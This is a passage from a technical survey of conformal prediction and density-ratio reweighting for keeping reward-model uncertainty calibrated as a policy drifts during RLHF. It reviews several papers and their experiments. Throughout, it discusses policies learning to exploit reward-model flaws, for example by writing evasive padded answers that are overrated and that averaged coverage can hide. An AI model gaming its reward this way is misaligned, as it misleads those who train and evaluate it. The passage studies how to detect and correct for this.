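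In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, three rounds of training corrected with the exact weights brought the policy close to the optimum, while standard training stagnated. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues shrink the weights by replacing each weight w with the relative ratio w/(0.9 + 0.1w), which cannot exceed 10, and then raising the result to the power 0.001.

The power alone turns a ratio of e^100 into about 1.1. With both steps, no pair can have a weight above 10^0.001, or 1.0023, although a ratio of e^−100 still gives a weight of about 0.9. In the normal model, the power alone would keep the effective sample size at 99.97% of the pairs even at 80 nats, so the reward model would train almost as if the pairs were unweighted. For a response of 106 tokens, the geometric mean of the token ratios requires a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, though Ackermann and colleagues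 suggest that a power of 0.001 approximates it.

After every 100,000 sampled responses, the full method retrains the reward model on the original labelled pairs with new weights. It also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and resets the optimiser and the value network, which predicts rewards during PPO. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response.

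| Task and model | Win rate, standard training | Win rate, three corrected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

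The weights probably explain only a small part of these gains. In an ablation with Pythia 1B, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, and resetting the optimiser and value network raised it only to 60.0%. Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Changing the reference, which requires no density ratios, therefore accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain after three rounds.

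The remaining 4.2 points could come from retraining rather than from the weights. A retrained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, which may stop the policy from exploiting the old ones. Retraining with every weight set to 1 would test this, but Ackermann and colleagues do not report such a run. The difference could also be due to chance, since the ablation used one random seed per method, and in the main experiment the standard deviation between seeds was 2.7 points for standard training and 1.7 for the corrected method.

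They also varied the power from 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into 1.1, to 0.03, which turns it into 20. After two rounds, the win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for standard training. If the weights caused most of the gain, strengthening them this much would probably have had a clearer effect. The experiments support retraining in rounds with a moving KL reference, but they provide little evidence about density ratios and do not measure whether the reward model's scores are calibrated.

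### Unknown source policies

The method requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues generated their own responses, so they had these probabilities, and they acknowledge that preference data from other policies would be harder to use. When several models wrote the calibration responses, the source probability of a response is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by how many responses each model wrote. Every model must therefore compute a probability for every response.

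If even one closed model wrote some of the calibration data, the density ratio can be impossible to compute. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku wrote some of Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibration answers, and outsiders cannot compute the probability of an arbitrary text under either model. Responses that people wrote also have no known probability.

Weighted preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, avoids the density ratio by weighting responses by their probability under the current policy alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this gives the right correction only if the source policy gives every response equal probability. The method still slightly outperformed DPO on summaries with Pythia 1B, by 47.0% to 43.7%, but a conformal guarantee needs the actual ratio.

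Even with a known model, the developer has to know how it generated the text. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their labelled pairs at temperature 1.0 and the policy's training responses at 0.7, which favours likely tokens more strongly. An exact ratio must use the probabilities at those temperatures. Li and colleagues list other sources of error:

- Top-p sampling drops the least likely tokens and rescales the rest, so the model's raw probabilities differ from the ones that produced the text.
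- Software that stores a response as text may later split it into different tokens.
- Discarding responses because of their reward changes the source distribution in a way that the model's probabilities do not reflect.

### Sampling and training software disagree

Reinforcement learning systems usually sample responses with a fast inference engine and compute updates with separate training software. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) identifies rounding as the main cause. The programs calculate differently, so they round differently, and the discrepancies accumulate over a response. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, rounds more coarsely than FP16: the next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16.

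Li and colleagues measured the gap at about 0.02 nats per token when the sampler stored its weights in the 8-bit format FP8, and below 0.001 nats per token with a BF16 sampler. Over long responses, the FP8 gap added up to 8.9 nats, a factor of about 7,300 in probability between two copies of the same policy. Normalising the importance weights would not remove this error, because the error grows with length and so distorts the balance between short and long responses.

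Errors on single tokens can be large even when the average error is small. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps of nearly 1 nat on some tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, enough to change the ratio by a factor of 2.7. In one run, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, while the KL divergence computed from the training software's probabilities stayed close to that of a stable run with no mismatch. A developer who monitors policy drift with this KL divergence could miss the problem.

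Yu and colleagues find the largest gaps in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token. In one such model, correcting every token with its exact ratio made the upper bound on the error of a policy update more than 20 times as large as with no correction, so Yu and colleagues cap the ratios.

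Better engineering can remove most of this mismatch. Qi and colleagues find that switching to FP16 nearly eliminates it, and the *Diagnosing* experiments used an inference engine that reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly. For a calibration set, recording each token's probability at the moment of sampling also helps. These fixes do not make the product of token ratios less variable when the policies themselves differ.

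### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

If the source probabilities are unavailable, a developer can estimate the ratio from samples. They train a classifier to tell the current policy's responses from the source policy's, which requires no quality labels. Let c(y) be the classifier's probability that response y came from the current policy. Bayes' rule then gives

w(y) = (number of source responses/number of current responses) · c(y)/(1 − c(y))

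If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of responses from the calibration data and the current policy, the density ratio for a response is c/(1 − c), where c is the probability that it came from the current policy. A response with c = 0.75 therefore has a ratio of 3. The formula is exact if the classifier's probabilities are exact, but when c is close to 1, a small error in c changes the ratio greatly. In the normal model at a KL divergence of 5 nats, a typical response from the current policy has a ratio of 148, which corresponds to c = 0.9933. If the classifier returns 0.999 instead, the estimated ratio is 999.

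*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes et al., 2020) found that classifiers typically estimate the ratio well when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats, but often fail badly beyond that. The paper calls such a gap a density chasm. In its one-dimensional example, the classifier can represent the true ratio but still fails because the sample is limited. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

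When two policies are easy to tell apart, a classifier can separate them while learning little beyond the most obvious difference. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) makes this point about a classifier that distinguishes images from noise, which can be highly accurate without learning much about images. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94% of one policy's stories began with the same line. A classifier could identify nearly all of that policy's stories from the line alone, without learning how the rest of the text had changed, and those other changes may matter more for the reward model's errors.

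The limit of 20 nats concerns how accurately a classifier can estimate the ratio. Even the exact ratio can be of little use well below that limit, since in the normal model it leaves almost no effective sample at 5 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues propose a chain of intermediate distributions between the source and the target. A separate classifier estimates the ratio for each neighbouring pair, and multiplying these estimates gives an estimate of the full ratio. Saved checkpoints of the policy could serve as the intermediate distributions. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier is trained only on its own pair but is then applied to samples from elsewhere in the chain. The paper instead proposes a single classifier that distinguishes several distributions at once. Either approach might improve the estimates, but the true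 weights would still be just as uneven.

### Coverage lost to estimation error

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) studies weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights. According to its bound, cited in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026), coverage falls below the target by at most the average absolute error of the weights, taken over the source policy's responses.

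In the earlier example with plain and padded answers, the true weights were 0.6 and 3. Suppose a classifier estimates them as 0.72 and 2.4. Plain answers make up five sixths of the calibration distribution, so the average error is (5 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.6)/6 = 0.2, and the bound guarantees only 70% coverage for a 90% target. The actual loss of coverage is at most half of this error, because both sets of weights average 1. The estimated weights describe a mix with 40% padded answers instead of 50%, and this difference can lower coverage by at most 10 percentage points.

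Rare responses with huge weights are the main difficulty. At 5 nats in the normal model, an estimate that assigns ordinary weights to the 0.08% of source responses with the largest true weights has an average error of at least about 0.5, so the bound guarantees only 40% coverage. A developer could easily overlook the error, since a calibration set of 1,000 responses would contain about one such response.

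Lei and Candès also prove that coverage approaches the target with more data if either the weights or the predicted quantiles of the label become accurate. For a reward model, accurate quantiles require accurate estimates of the spread of ratings for every kind of response the new policy produces, and policy training tends to make those estimates less accurate.

### Flattening the weights

Raising the weights to a power η below 1, as Ackermann and colleagues do, increases the effective sample size but corrects only part of the shift. The weighted calibration responses then represent a distribution between the source and current policies. In the normal model, the effective sample size is the number of labels times exp(−2η² · KL), and the remaining KL divergence to the current policy is (1 − η)² · KL.

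At a KL divergence of 5 nats, raising the weights to a power of 0.5 gives 10,000 labels an effective sample size of about 820. This leaves 1.25 nats uncorrected, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 57 percentage points, so intervals with a 90% target could cover as little as 33% of responses. A power of 0.96 would limit the loss of coverage to about 5 points, but would reduce the effective sample size to about one. With Ackermann and colleagues' power of 0.001, the intervals would be almost the same as without weights.

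Relative ratios make a similar compromise by comparing the current policy with a blend of both policies, which prevents extreme weights but no longer gives the exact correction. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound applies to exact weights and limits the reward model's loss rather than coverage. They tested flattened and relative ratios on summaries and chat responses, but only for training.

### Clipping with a higher target

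Wang and Goel replace every weight above a cap B with B and raise the coverage target to compensate. They estimate the clipped ratio directly, by choosing the function w with values between 0 and B that minimises

½ · (average of w² over source responses) − (average of w over current responses)

Clipping removes some of the current policy's probability from the calculation. Exact weights average 1 over the source policy's responses, so the missing amount is

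Δ = 1 − average of min(w, B)

which the developer can estimate from unlabelled source responses. If clipped weights average 0.96, Δ is 4 percentage points. The method then uses a target of 1 − α + Δ + 3ε, where ε allows for estimation error.

The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets, if the family of functions from which it chooses w contains the true ratio before clipping. Otherwise, coverage can fall short by an amount that cannot be determined from the data. A stronger guarantee holds for most individual calibration sets and also limits how far coverage can exceed the target, but it needs more labels as B grows. A developer with exact probabilities from both policies could clip the exact ratios and avoid the assumption about the family of functions.

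Clipping works best when the largest weights belong to a small share of the current policy's responses. In Wang and Goel's example, the squared weights have an infinite average, so the effective sample size tends to zero as a share of the labels. Even so, clipping the weights at B requires raising the target by only Δ = 1/(4B), which is 5 percentage points for a cap of 5.

Policy drift is harder to correct for. At 1 nat in the normal model, a cap of 15 gives a Δ of about 5 points, so a target of 95% would restore 90% coverage. At 5 nats, a cap of 30 gives a Δ of 58 points, so the required target exceeds 100% and every interval must include all possible ratings. Reducing Δ to 5 points would require a cap of about 12,000.

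Wang and Goel tested the method on synthetic data and on wildlife camera photographs showing 182 species, which the model had to identify. The test photographs came from cameras in different places from those used for calibration. Ordinary split conformal prediction fell short of the 80% coverage target on the test photographs. Weighted methods with and without clipping both averaged close to 80%, and clipping gave the most consistent coverage over 30 trials. Caps of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage.

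### Kernel mean matching

Another approach looks for weights that make the calibration set resemble the new data, without estimating the density ratio. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights between 0 and a cap B so that the weighted averages of many input features over the calibration set are as close as possible to their averages over the new inputs. The remaining difference between the averages is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

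With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration labels, the error in coverage is at most

K · MMD + 2e + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))/√(effective sample size)

where K and e describe how well the chosen features can represent the link between an input and its nonconformity score. The developer does not know K or e. The last term is also large in practice. At 95% confidence, it is 62 percentage points for an effective sample size of 100, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 15,500. The bound explains why close matching and even weights both matter, but it does not provide a usable guarantee for a calibration set of ordinary size.

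The selective version of the method also drops new inputs that have few similar calibration examples, then recomputes the weights for the rest. In the experiments, it kept half of the new inputs, and its guarantee covers only that half.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested both versions on five sets of molecules, using the 15% of each set farthest from the average as new data. The table gives the average gap between target and actual coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%.

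| Property predicted | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (AMES) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Passage into the brain (BBB-Martins) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Heart toxicity (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Classifier weights helped greatly on Tox21 but hurt overall on the HIV data. Kernel mean matching did better than using no weights in every case. The selective version had the smallest gaps, though this is partly because it leaves out the molecules for which coverage is hardest to correct.

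In drug discovery, a chemist can set aside unfamiliar molecules for laboratory tests, but reinforcement learning requires a reward for every sampled response. The method would drop the responses least like the source policy's, including any in which the policy has learned to exploit a new flaw in the reward model. A developer could send the dropped responses to human raters, but labeling half of all responses would soon take more labels than the original calibration set.

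The features also limit what the weights can correct. Laghuvarapu and colleagues describe each molecule by 64 numbers from the last hidden layer of their prediction model. If two molecules have the same 64 numbers, the method gives them the same weight, even if the model's errors on them are very different.

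## Reweighting in embeddings and judge features

Density ratios over full responses vary too much for reweighting to work well with a calibration set of ordinary size. A developer can get steadier ratios by reducing each response to a small summary Z, such as a judge's score or a few features of the text, and comparing only how often the current policy and the calibration policy produce each value of Z. Reweighting by these ratios corrects the intervals if responses with the same Z have the same distribution of labels under both policies. Policy training can easily break this condition.

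### Coarse and fine summaries

The ratio for a value of Z is the full-text ratio averaged over the source policy's responses with that value. Averaging smooths out extreme ratios, so the theoretical effective sample size with Z is at least as large as with the full text.

Weighting by Z averages the full-text ratio over source responses with the same Z. Under covariate shift, this does no harm if the ratio is uncorrelated with the label among those responses. But training favours responses that the reward model overrates. If Z doesn't separate these from responses that the model rates accurately, the overrated ones become a larger share of the responses with that Z. The average label for that Z then gets worse, and the weights don't correct for the change.

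Suppose padded answers are either honest answers with some filler or evasive ones that use filler to hide the lack of an answer. The current policy still writes equal numbers of plain and padded answers, but most of the padded ones are now evasive.

| | Plain | Padded, honest | Padded, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under the source policy | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Share under the current policy | 50% | 17% | 33% |
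| Weight if Z is plain or padded | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight if Z separates all three | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Coverage with the two-group weights | 98% | 94% | 58% |

The two-group weights would give 90% coverage if two thirds of padded answers were still honest, but the actual coverage is 84%. Separating all three kinds would fix this, but the effective sample size would fall from 56% of the labels to 39%, and the developer would have to know about evasive padding in advance. Each further distinction makes the weights less even, until every response has its own Z and the weights are the full-text ratios again.

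Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, bound the loss for any fixed set of groups. Their method counts how often each group occurs in unlabelled samples from both distributions. It then returns every label that weighted conformal prediction would include for any ratios compatible with the counts. Coverage is at least

1 − α − δ − τ − κ

where δ is a small allowance for misleading counts, τ measures how much the mix of inputs within groups has changed, and κ measures how much the labels for a given input have changed. In the example, κ is zero and τ is 17 percentage points, so the actual loss of 6 points is well within the bound.

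Unlabelled data cannot set an upper limit on τ or κ without further assumptions. Shihab and Afrin also prove that if the labels for each input may change arbitrarily, any method that guarantees 90% coverage of a two-valued label must return at least 1.8 labels on average. A developer could match that average with no data by returning both labels for a random 90% of inputs and an empty set for the rest.

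They tested the method on eight LLM judges and 336 transfers from one task to another, using three groups learned from word frequencies. At a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 88.2% coverage and their method averaged 96.2%. However, their method's prediction sets contained an average of 1.87 of the two possible labels, and a rule that uses no data would average 1.92 labels at the same coverage. Labelled samples from both tasks showed that the average label within a group had changed between tasks in 71 of the 336 transfers.

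### Prompt embeddings

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use a finer summary of each prompt, a 384-number embedding that places prompts with similar meanings close together. They get the ratios from a classifier that separates calibration prompts from new ones.

Even with embeddings, a new prompt can have a far larger weight than any calibration prompt, and weighted conformal prediction then returns every possible answer. Lin and colleagues avoid this by giving all new prompts the same weight, equal to the largest calibration weight. This weight is between 1/(m + 1) and 1/(√m + 1) of the total, where m is the effective sample size. At a 90% target, the threshold is therefore always finite when m is at least 81 and always infinite when m is below 9.

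This tempering removes a useful warning, because a very unfamiliar prompt now gets the same finite threshold as a familiar one. It also weakens the guarantee. Under an independence assumption, coverage can fall short by up to twice the weighted average distance between the error distributions of the calibration prompts and the new prompt. That distance can be large even when the ratios are exact.

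Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, which they divide into 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models. With ordinary split conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models fell below the target on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median coverage of all 16 models and helped most where coverage had been lowest, but it produced modestly larger sets. Lin and colleagues did not compare it with other conformal methods for shifted data.

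These tests changed the questions but kept the same language model, whereas policy drift changes the responses while the prompts still come from the same pool. The exact ratios over prompt embeddings would then all be 1, and the method would give the same intervals as ordinary split conformal prediction. Embedding the response together with the prompt could reveal the drift, but an honest and an evasive answer to the same question may have very similar embeddings.

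### The judge's score as a summary

If the policy started from the source policy and reached the exact optimum for a single prompt, a response's density ratio would depend only on its reward score. The score would then be an ideal summary, though its ratios would be just as uneven as the full-text ones. The score is no longer enough when prompts are pooled. In the earlier two-prompt example, the share of good responses among those scored exactly 0.8 fell from 80% to 47%, and no weight based on the score alone can correct that.

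Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting by judge score on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They estimated the average quality of five policies rather than building intervals, and they treated GPT-5's grades as the truth. With the full-text ratios, the effective sample size was below 1% of the responses. Replacing those ratios with smoother weights that follow the judge's score raised it above 80%.

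Even so, the reweighted estimates identified the better of two policies only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. The weights seemed reliable because they were nearly even, but the source policy had seldom written the kinds of responses typical of the other policies. A high effective sample size for Z is therefore weak evidence that the calibration set represents the current policy.

Landesberg and Narayan did much better by sampling new responses from each policy and converting the judge's scores into expected grades. This ranked 94% of the pairs correctly on average. The conversion was fitted on the source policy and also worked for three others, but it overestimated a deliberately unhelpful policy's grades by 0.31 on average. Adding response length to the summary improved the rankings.

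### Judge features during policy training

A summary can also consist of features chosen to explain a judge's mistakes. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose this approach, called Robust Weighted Conformal Inference, in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*. They argue that full text contains too much information to reweight reliably. Their guarantee applies to the features, so it still requires the distribution of labels given those features to stay the same. In tests with new models, response policies and topics, the method's coverage was closer to the target than that of the other methods they tried.

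Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, adapt the method to policy training on prompts without known answers. In their main experiment, the policy first trains on labelled maths problems. It then writes eight answers to each of 256 more labelled maths problems. A frozen judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads each group of eight without the reference answer and gives every response a 0, 0.5 or 1 on five features:

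- whether the judge can verify the answer
- whether the reasoning supports the answer
- whether the response meets the task's requirements
- how many of the other seven responses give the same answer
- whether this answer has more support than any alternative

Answers to 160 of the problems train a small model that predicts correctness from these features. Answers to the other 96 supply the calibration errors. The model and the errors then stay fixed, while each training update on unlabelled prompts repeats four steps:

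1. Sample eight responses to each training prompt, plus 768 responses to a separate set of prompts, and have the judge extract the features of both.
2. Train a classifier to tell the 768 new responses from the old ones by their features, and convert its probabilities into density ratios.
3. Compute a weighted conformal interval for the correctness of each training response.
4. Compare the intervals within each group and update the policy.

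The method needs no new labels during training, but it needs many extra responses. Over the whole run, Lee and colleagues generated 57,600 responses just to re-estimate the ratios, compared with 37,120 unlabelled responses to update the policy.

Two of Lee and colleagues' choices weaken the coverage guarantee. Their calibration set has eight answers per problem, which breaks exchangeability. They also clip the weights at the 95th percentile without raising the coverage target to compensate, a correction that Wang and Goel make.

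The larger risk comes from using maths problems for the calibration labels and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark in many subjects, for the unlabelled training prompts. Five of eight responses will rarely agree on a wrong answer by chance when answers are open-ended, but such agreement is much more likely with a short list of options. The same features can therefore mean a lower probability that a response is correct. Policy training can have a similar effect if it makes the policy's wrong answers more uniform, and better density ratios would not fix either problem.

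### Comparing intervals in pairs

Range-GRPO uses each interval's midpoint c and half-width h to compute the advantage of response i in a group of G responses:

advantage_i = (1/G) · Σ w_ij · (c_i − c_j), where w_ij = λ/(h_i + h_j + λ)

The sum runs over the other responses, and λ sets how much wider intervals reduce a comparison's weight. If every interval has zero width, all the weights are 1 and the advantage is the response's reward minus the group mean, as in GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

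UARM scales each GRPO advantage by a positive number based on interval width, so it cannot change the advantage's sign. Range-GRPO weights the comparisons before adding them up, so a negative advantage can become positive if a response's unfavourable comparisons involve wider intervals than its favourable ones.

This can correct the earlier example in which a reward model scored a helpful answer 8 and a long, repetitive one 20. The helpful answer scores 12 points below the repetitive one, and its leads over the other two answers add up to only 8 points, so its ordinary advantage is negative. Suppose λ is 10, and the half-width is 10 for the repetitive answer and 1 for each of the others. The comparison with the repetitive answer gets a weight of 0.48, and the other two comparisons get 0.83 each. The helpful answer's advantage becomes (−12 · 0.48 + 8 · 0.83)/4, or about +0.2.

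The correction depends on the repetitive answer having a wide interval. If the features cannot distinguish it from good answers that also score highly, its interval will be as narrow as theirs and the helpful answer will still have a negative advantage.

Lee and colleagues describe a group of eight responses from their training logs. One was wrong, with an interval from 0 to 0.12, and six were correct, with intervals from 0.71 to 1. The eighth was also correct, but its interval ran from 0.48 to 1, which put its midpoint just below the group mean. Pairwise weighting with λ = 1 changed its advantage from about −0.002 to +0.003. This change of sign probably had little effect on the update, since the wrong response's advantage without weighting was −0.68.

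### Coverage and accuracy in the experiments

Lee and colleagues measured coverage in a synthetic task in which GPT-2-small learns to pick one of ten words according to a hidden ranking rule. The features are five properties of the chosen word, such as its frequency, and the task uses no judge. With a 90% target, the intervals contained the true reward for 93.05% of unlabelled responses. With the other ways of computing advantages, coverage ranged from 92.6% to 94.4%.

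The ranking rule depends mostly on word length, which is not one of the five features, so the reward for a given set of features probably changed as the policy learned to choose shorter words. Average coverage still stayed above the target. But these figures are averages over all of training, so coverage could have been low for part of it. Every method also used the same reweighting, so the experiment cannot show whether unweighted intervals would have done as well.

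The final policy picked the best word 39.4% of the time with Range-GRPO, 31.8% with the best method that used a single number from each interval, and 20.4% with UARM. Results varied widely across the three random seeds, with standard deviations of 7.7 points for Range-GRPO and 14.1 for the runner-up.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 labelled maths prompts and 1,024 unlabelled MMLU-Pro prompts. TraPO, the strongest existing method in the comparison, selects unlabelled examples where the policy's progress resembles its progress on labelled ones.

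| Training method | Average accuracy, maths | Average accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| TraPO | 40.6% | 52.9% |
| UARM | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7% | 56.6% |
| Labels for all 2,048 prompts | 41.9% | 57.8% |

Range-GRPO performed nearly as well as training with twice as many labels. However, Lee and colleagues ran each of their own configurations only once. Their UARM run also used a different reward model and a third of the learning rate, so the gap between the two methods may not be due to the pairwise comparisons.

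They report no coverage for this experiment, and better accuracy is not evidence that the intervals are valid. Correctness is either 0 or 1, so an interval can contain the label only if it reaches one of those ends. If every interval in the logged example were half as wide around the same midpoint, none would reach 0 or 1 and coverage would be zero. The policy could still learn almost the same thing, because the last response's advantage would still be positive, at about +0.001, and the wrong response's would still be strongly negative.

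The interval widths in Lee and colleagues' work also add little information beyond the predicted probability of correctness. They scale each interval by how close that probability is to 0 or 1, so a confident prediction automatically gets a narrow interval. The intervals from 0.48 to 1 and from 0.71 to 1 both contain "correct" (1) and exclude "incorrect" (0), so coverage gives no reason to trust one more than the other.

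### Training a reward model on shared features

A developer can train the reward model to use features that are equally common in old and new responses, instead of reweighting the features. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL, which needs labelled preference pairs from the source distribution but only unlabelled examples from the new one.

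DIAL adds two output layers to a language model. One predicts rewards and learns from the labelled pairs in the usual way. The other, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the old and new embeddings. This is the smallest average distance that one set would have to move to match the other. Training alternates between improving the critic's estimate and changing the embeddings to reduce the Wasserstein distance.

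This can improve accuracy by discouraging the reward model from relying on cues that work only on the old data. Wu and Choudhury tested it on lists of five foods, one of which was the odd one out. A reward model trained on lists of four fruits and one other food can succeed by learning "not a fruit", which is useless for lists of vegetables. Across 20 such transfers between kinds of food, average accuracy was 32% with ordinary training and 56% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing. The gains were smaller on real preference data, where average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when moving from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when moving from formal to informal writing.

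They also used DIAL during policy training. A small Gemma model learned when to comply with or refuse requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes through 227 prompts, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses without new labels. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts. They did not measure calibration or coverage.

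Wu and Choudhury prove that the error rate on new pairs is at most the error rate on old pairs plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the old and new texts. Training reduces the distance between the texts' embeddings, which is different from the distance between the texts themselves. They acknowledge that a model could align the embeddings of fruits in one task with those of vegetables in another and still learn the wrong reward. Even a valid bound on the average error rate would not give the distribution of errors needed to construct an interval.

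Policy drift makes such misalignment likely, because training is supposed to change how common good responses are. If one sixth of the old responses and half of the new ones are padded, an embedding that separates padded from plain answers cannot have the same distribution for old and new responses. To make the two distributions match exactly, the reward model would have to ignore padding or treat a third of the new responses as plain when they are padded. If padded answers have larger errors, conformal intervals around its rewards would then have the wrong coverage. Reweighting would not help, because all the density ratios over the embeddings would be 1.

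## Adaptive conformal methods and fresh labels during training

Reweighting fails when responses with the same features become worse, and detecting this requires labels on the current policy's responses. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, uses each new label to widen or narrow the next interval. It keeps average coverage over a training run close to the target however the policy changes, but the intervals can still be bad for long stretches of the run.

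### One update per label

The method replaces the fixed error level α with a working level α_t, which sets the interval for the t-th labelled response. Once the label arrives, the developer computes

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a 90% target and γ = 0.05, a hit raises the working level by 0.005 and a miss lowers it by 0.045. The table follows six labels, using 99 old errors to turn each level into an interval.

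| Label | α_t | q | Interval contains the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest error | yes |
| 2 | 0.105 | 90th smallest error | yes |
| 3 | 0.110 | 89th smallest error | no |
| 4 | 0.065 | 94th smallest error | no |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98th smallest error | no |
| 6 | −0.025 | infinite | yes |

Three misses in a row push the level below zero, which makes the next seven intervals infinite, so they include every possible rating. After those seven, the level has climbed back to 0.01, and q is the 99th smallest error.

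The 99 errors can all come from the source policy. If they have become too small, the update uses a higher quantile until the intervals miss only one label in ten.

### Why the average needs no assumption about the shift

Adding up T updates gives α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ · (αT − number of misses). Dividing by γT and rearranging,

miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT)

The working level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the next update raises the level. Above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so the next update lowers it. A single update changes the level by less than γ, which keeps it between −γ and 1 + γ. The miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

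(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT)

With γ = 0.05 and α_1 = 0.1, this bound is 0.19 after 100 labels and 0.019 after 1,000. Most of the 0.19 covers the case where the intervals are too wide and the miss rate is below 10%. After 100 labels, the miss rate can exceed 10% by at most 0.15/(0.05 · 100), or 3 percentage points, because the level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.05.

The argument uses only arithmetic, so it holds no matter how the policy, the annotators and even the reward model change between labels.

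Gibbs and Candès tested the method with γ = 0.005 on the volatility of 12 stocks and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, which they ordered by time zone. With a fixed level, coverage sometimes fell far below 90%, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if hits and misses were independent. But when they stopped dividing each volatility error by the predicted volatility, even the adaptive method's coverage swung widely. Dividing a reward model's errors by the predicted spread of the ratings might steady coverage in the same way, if the predicted spread stays accurate.

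### What the average can hide

Nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one have exactly 90% coverage, but none of them is useful. Adaptive conformal inference can come close to this pattern. With a step size of γ = 10, it typically cycles through one empty interval, eight infinite intervals and one ordinary interval. The bound on its coverage error still looks excellent, at 0.011 after 100 labels, because large steps correct the average quickly.

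The method can also return useless intervals when the step size is sensible. If the calibration set in Dandapanthula and colleagues' toy model contains no bad outputs, every calibration error is zero. In that case, a finite interval misses 60% of the new labels after training, so the method can reach 90% coverage only by returning an infinite interval five times out of six.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe average coverage over the stream of data as a weaker guarantee than ordinary coverage. It has a further weakness for reward scores, because the policy responds to the rewards. Suppose a developer uses the lower end of each interval, the score minus q, as a cautious reward. If the policy starts to write padded answers that the reward model overrates, misses become more common and q rises until average coverage is restored.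 But q rises by the same amount for every response, so it cancels out in GRPO and the policy has as much incentive to pad as before.

Adaptive methods can also have poor coverage on rare kinds of response. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied systems that choose one of several actions and observe only that action's outcome. In one test, some actions had a selection probability as low as 0.1%. The nominal 90% intervals from adaptive conformal inference covered only about 42% of the outcomes that the worst-covered action would have had. Such a failure barely changes average coverage because the system rarely takes that action. Poor coverage of evasive answers that the policy seldom writes could likewise go unnoticed until training makes them common.

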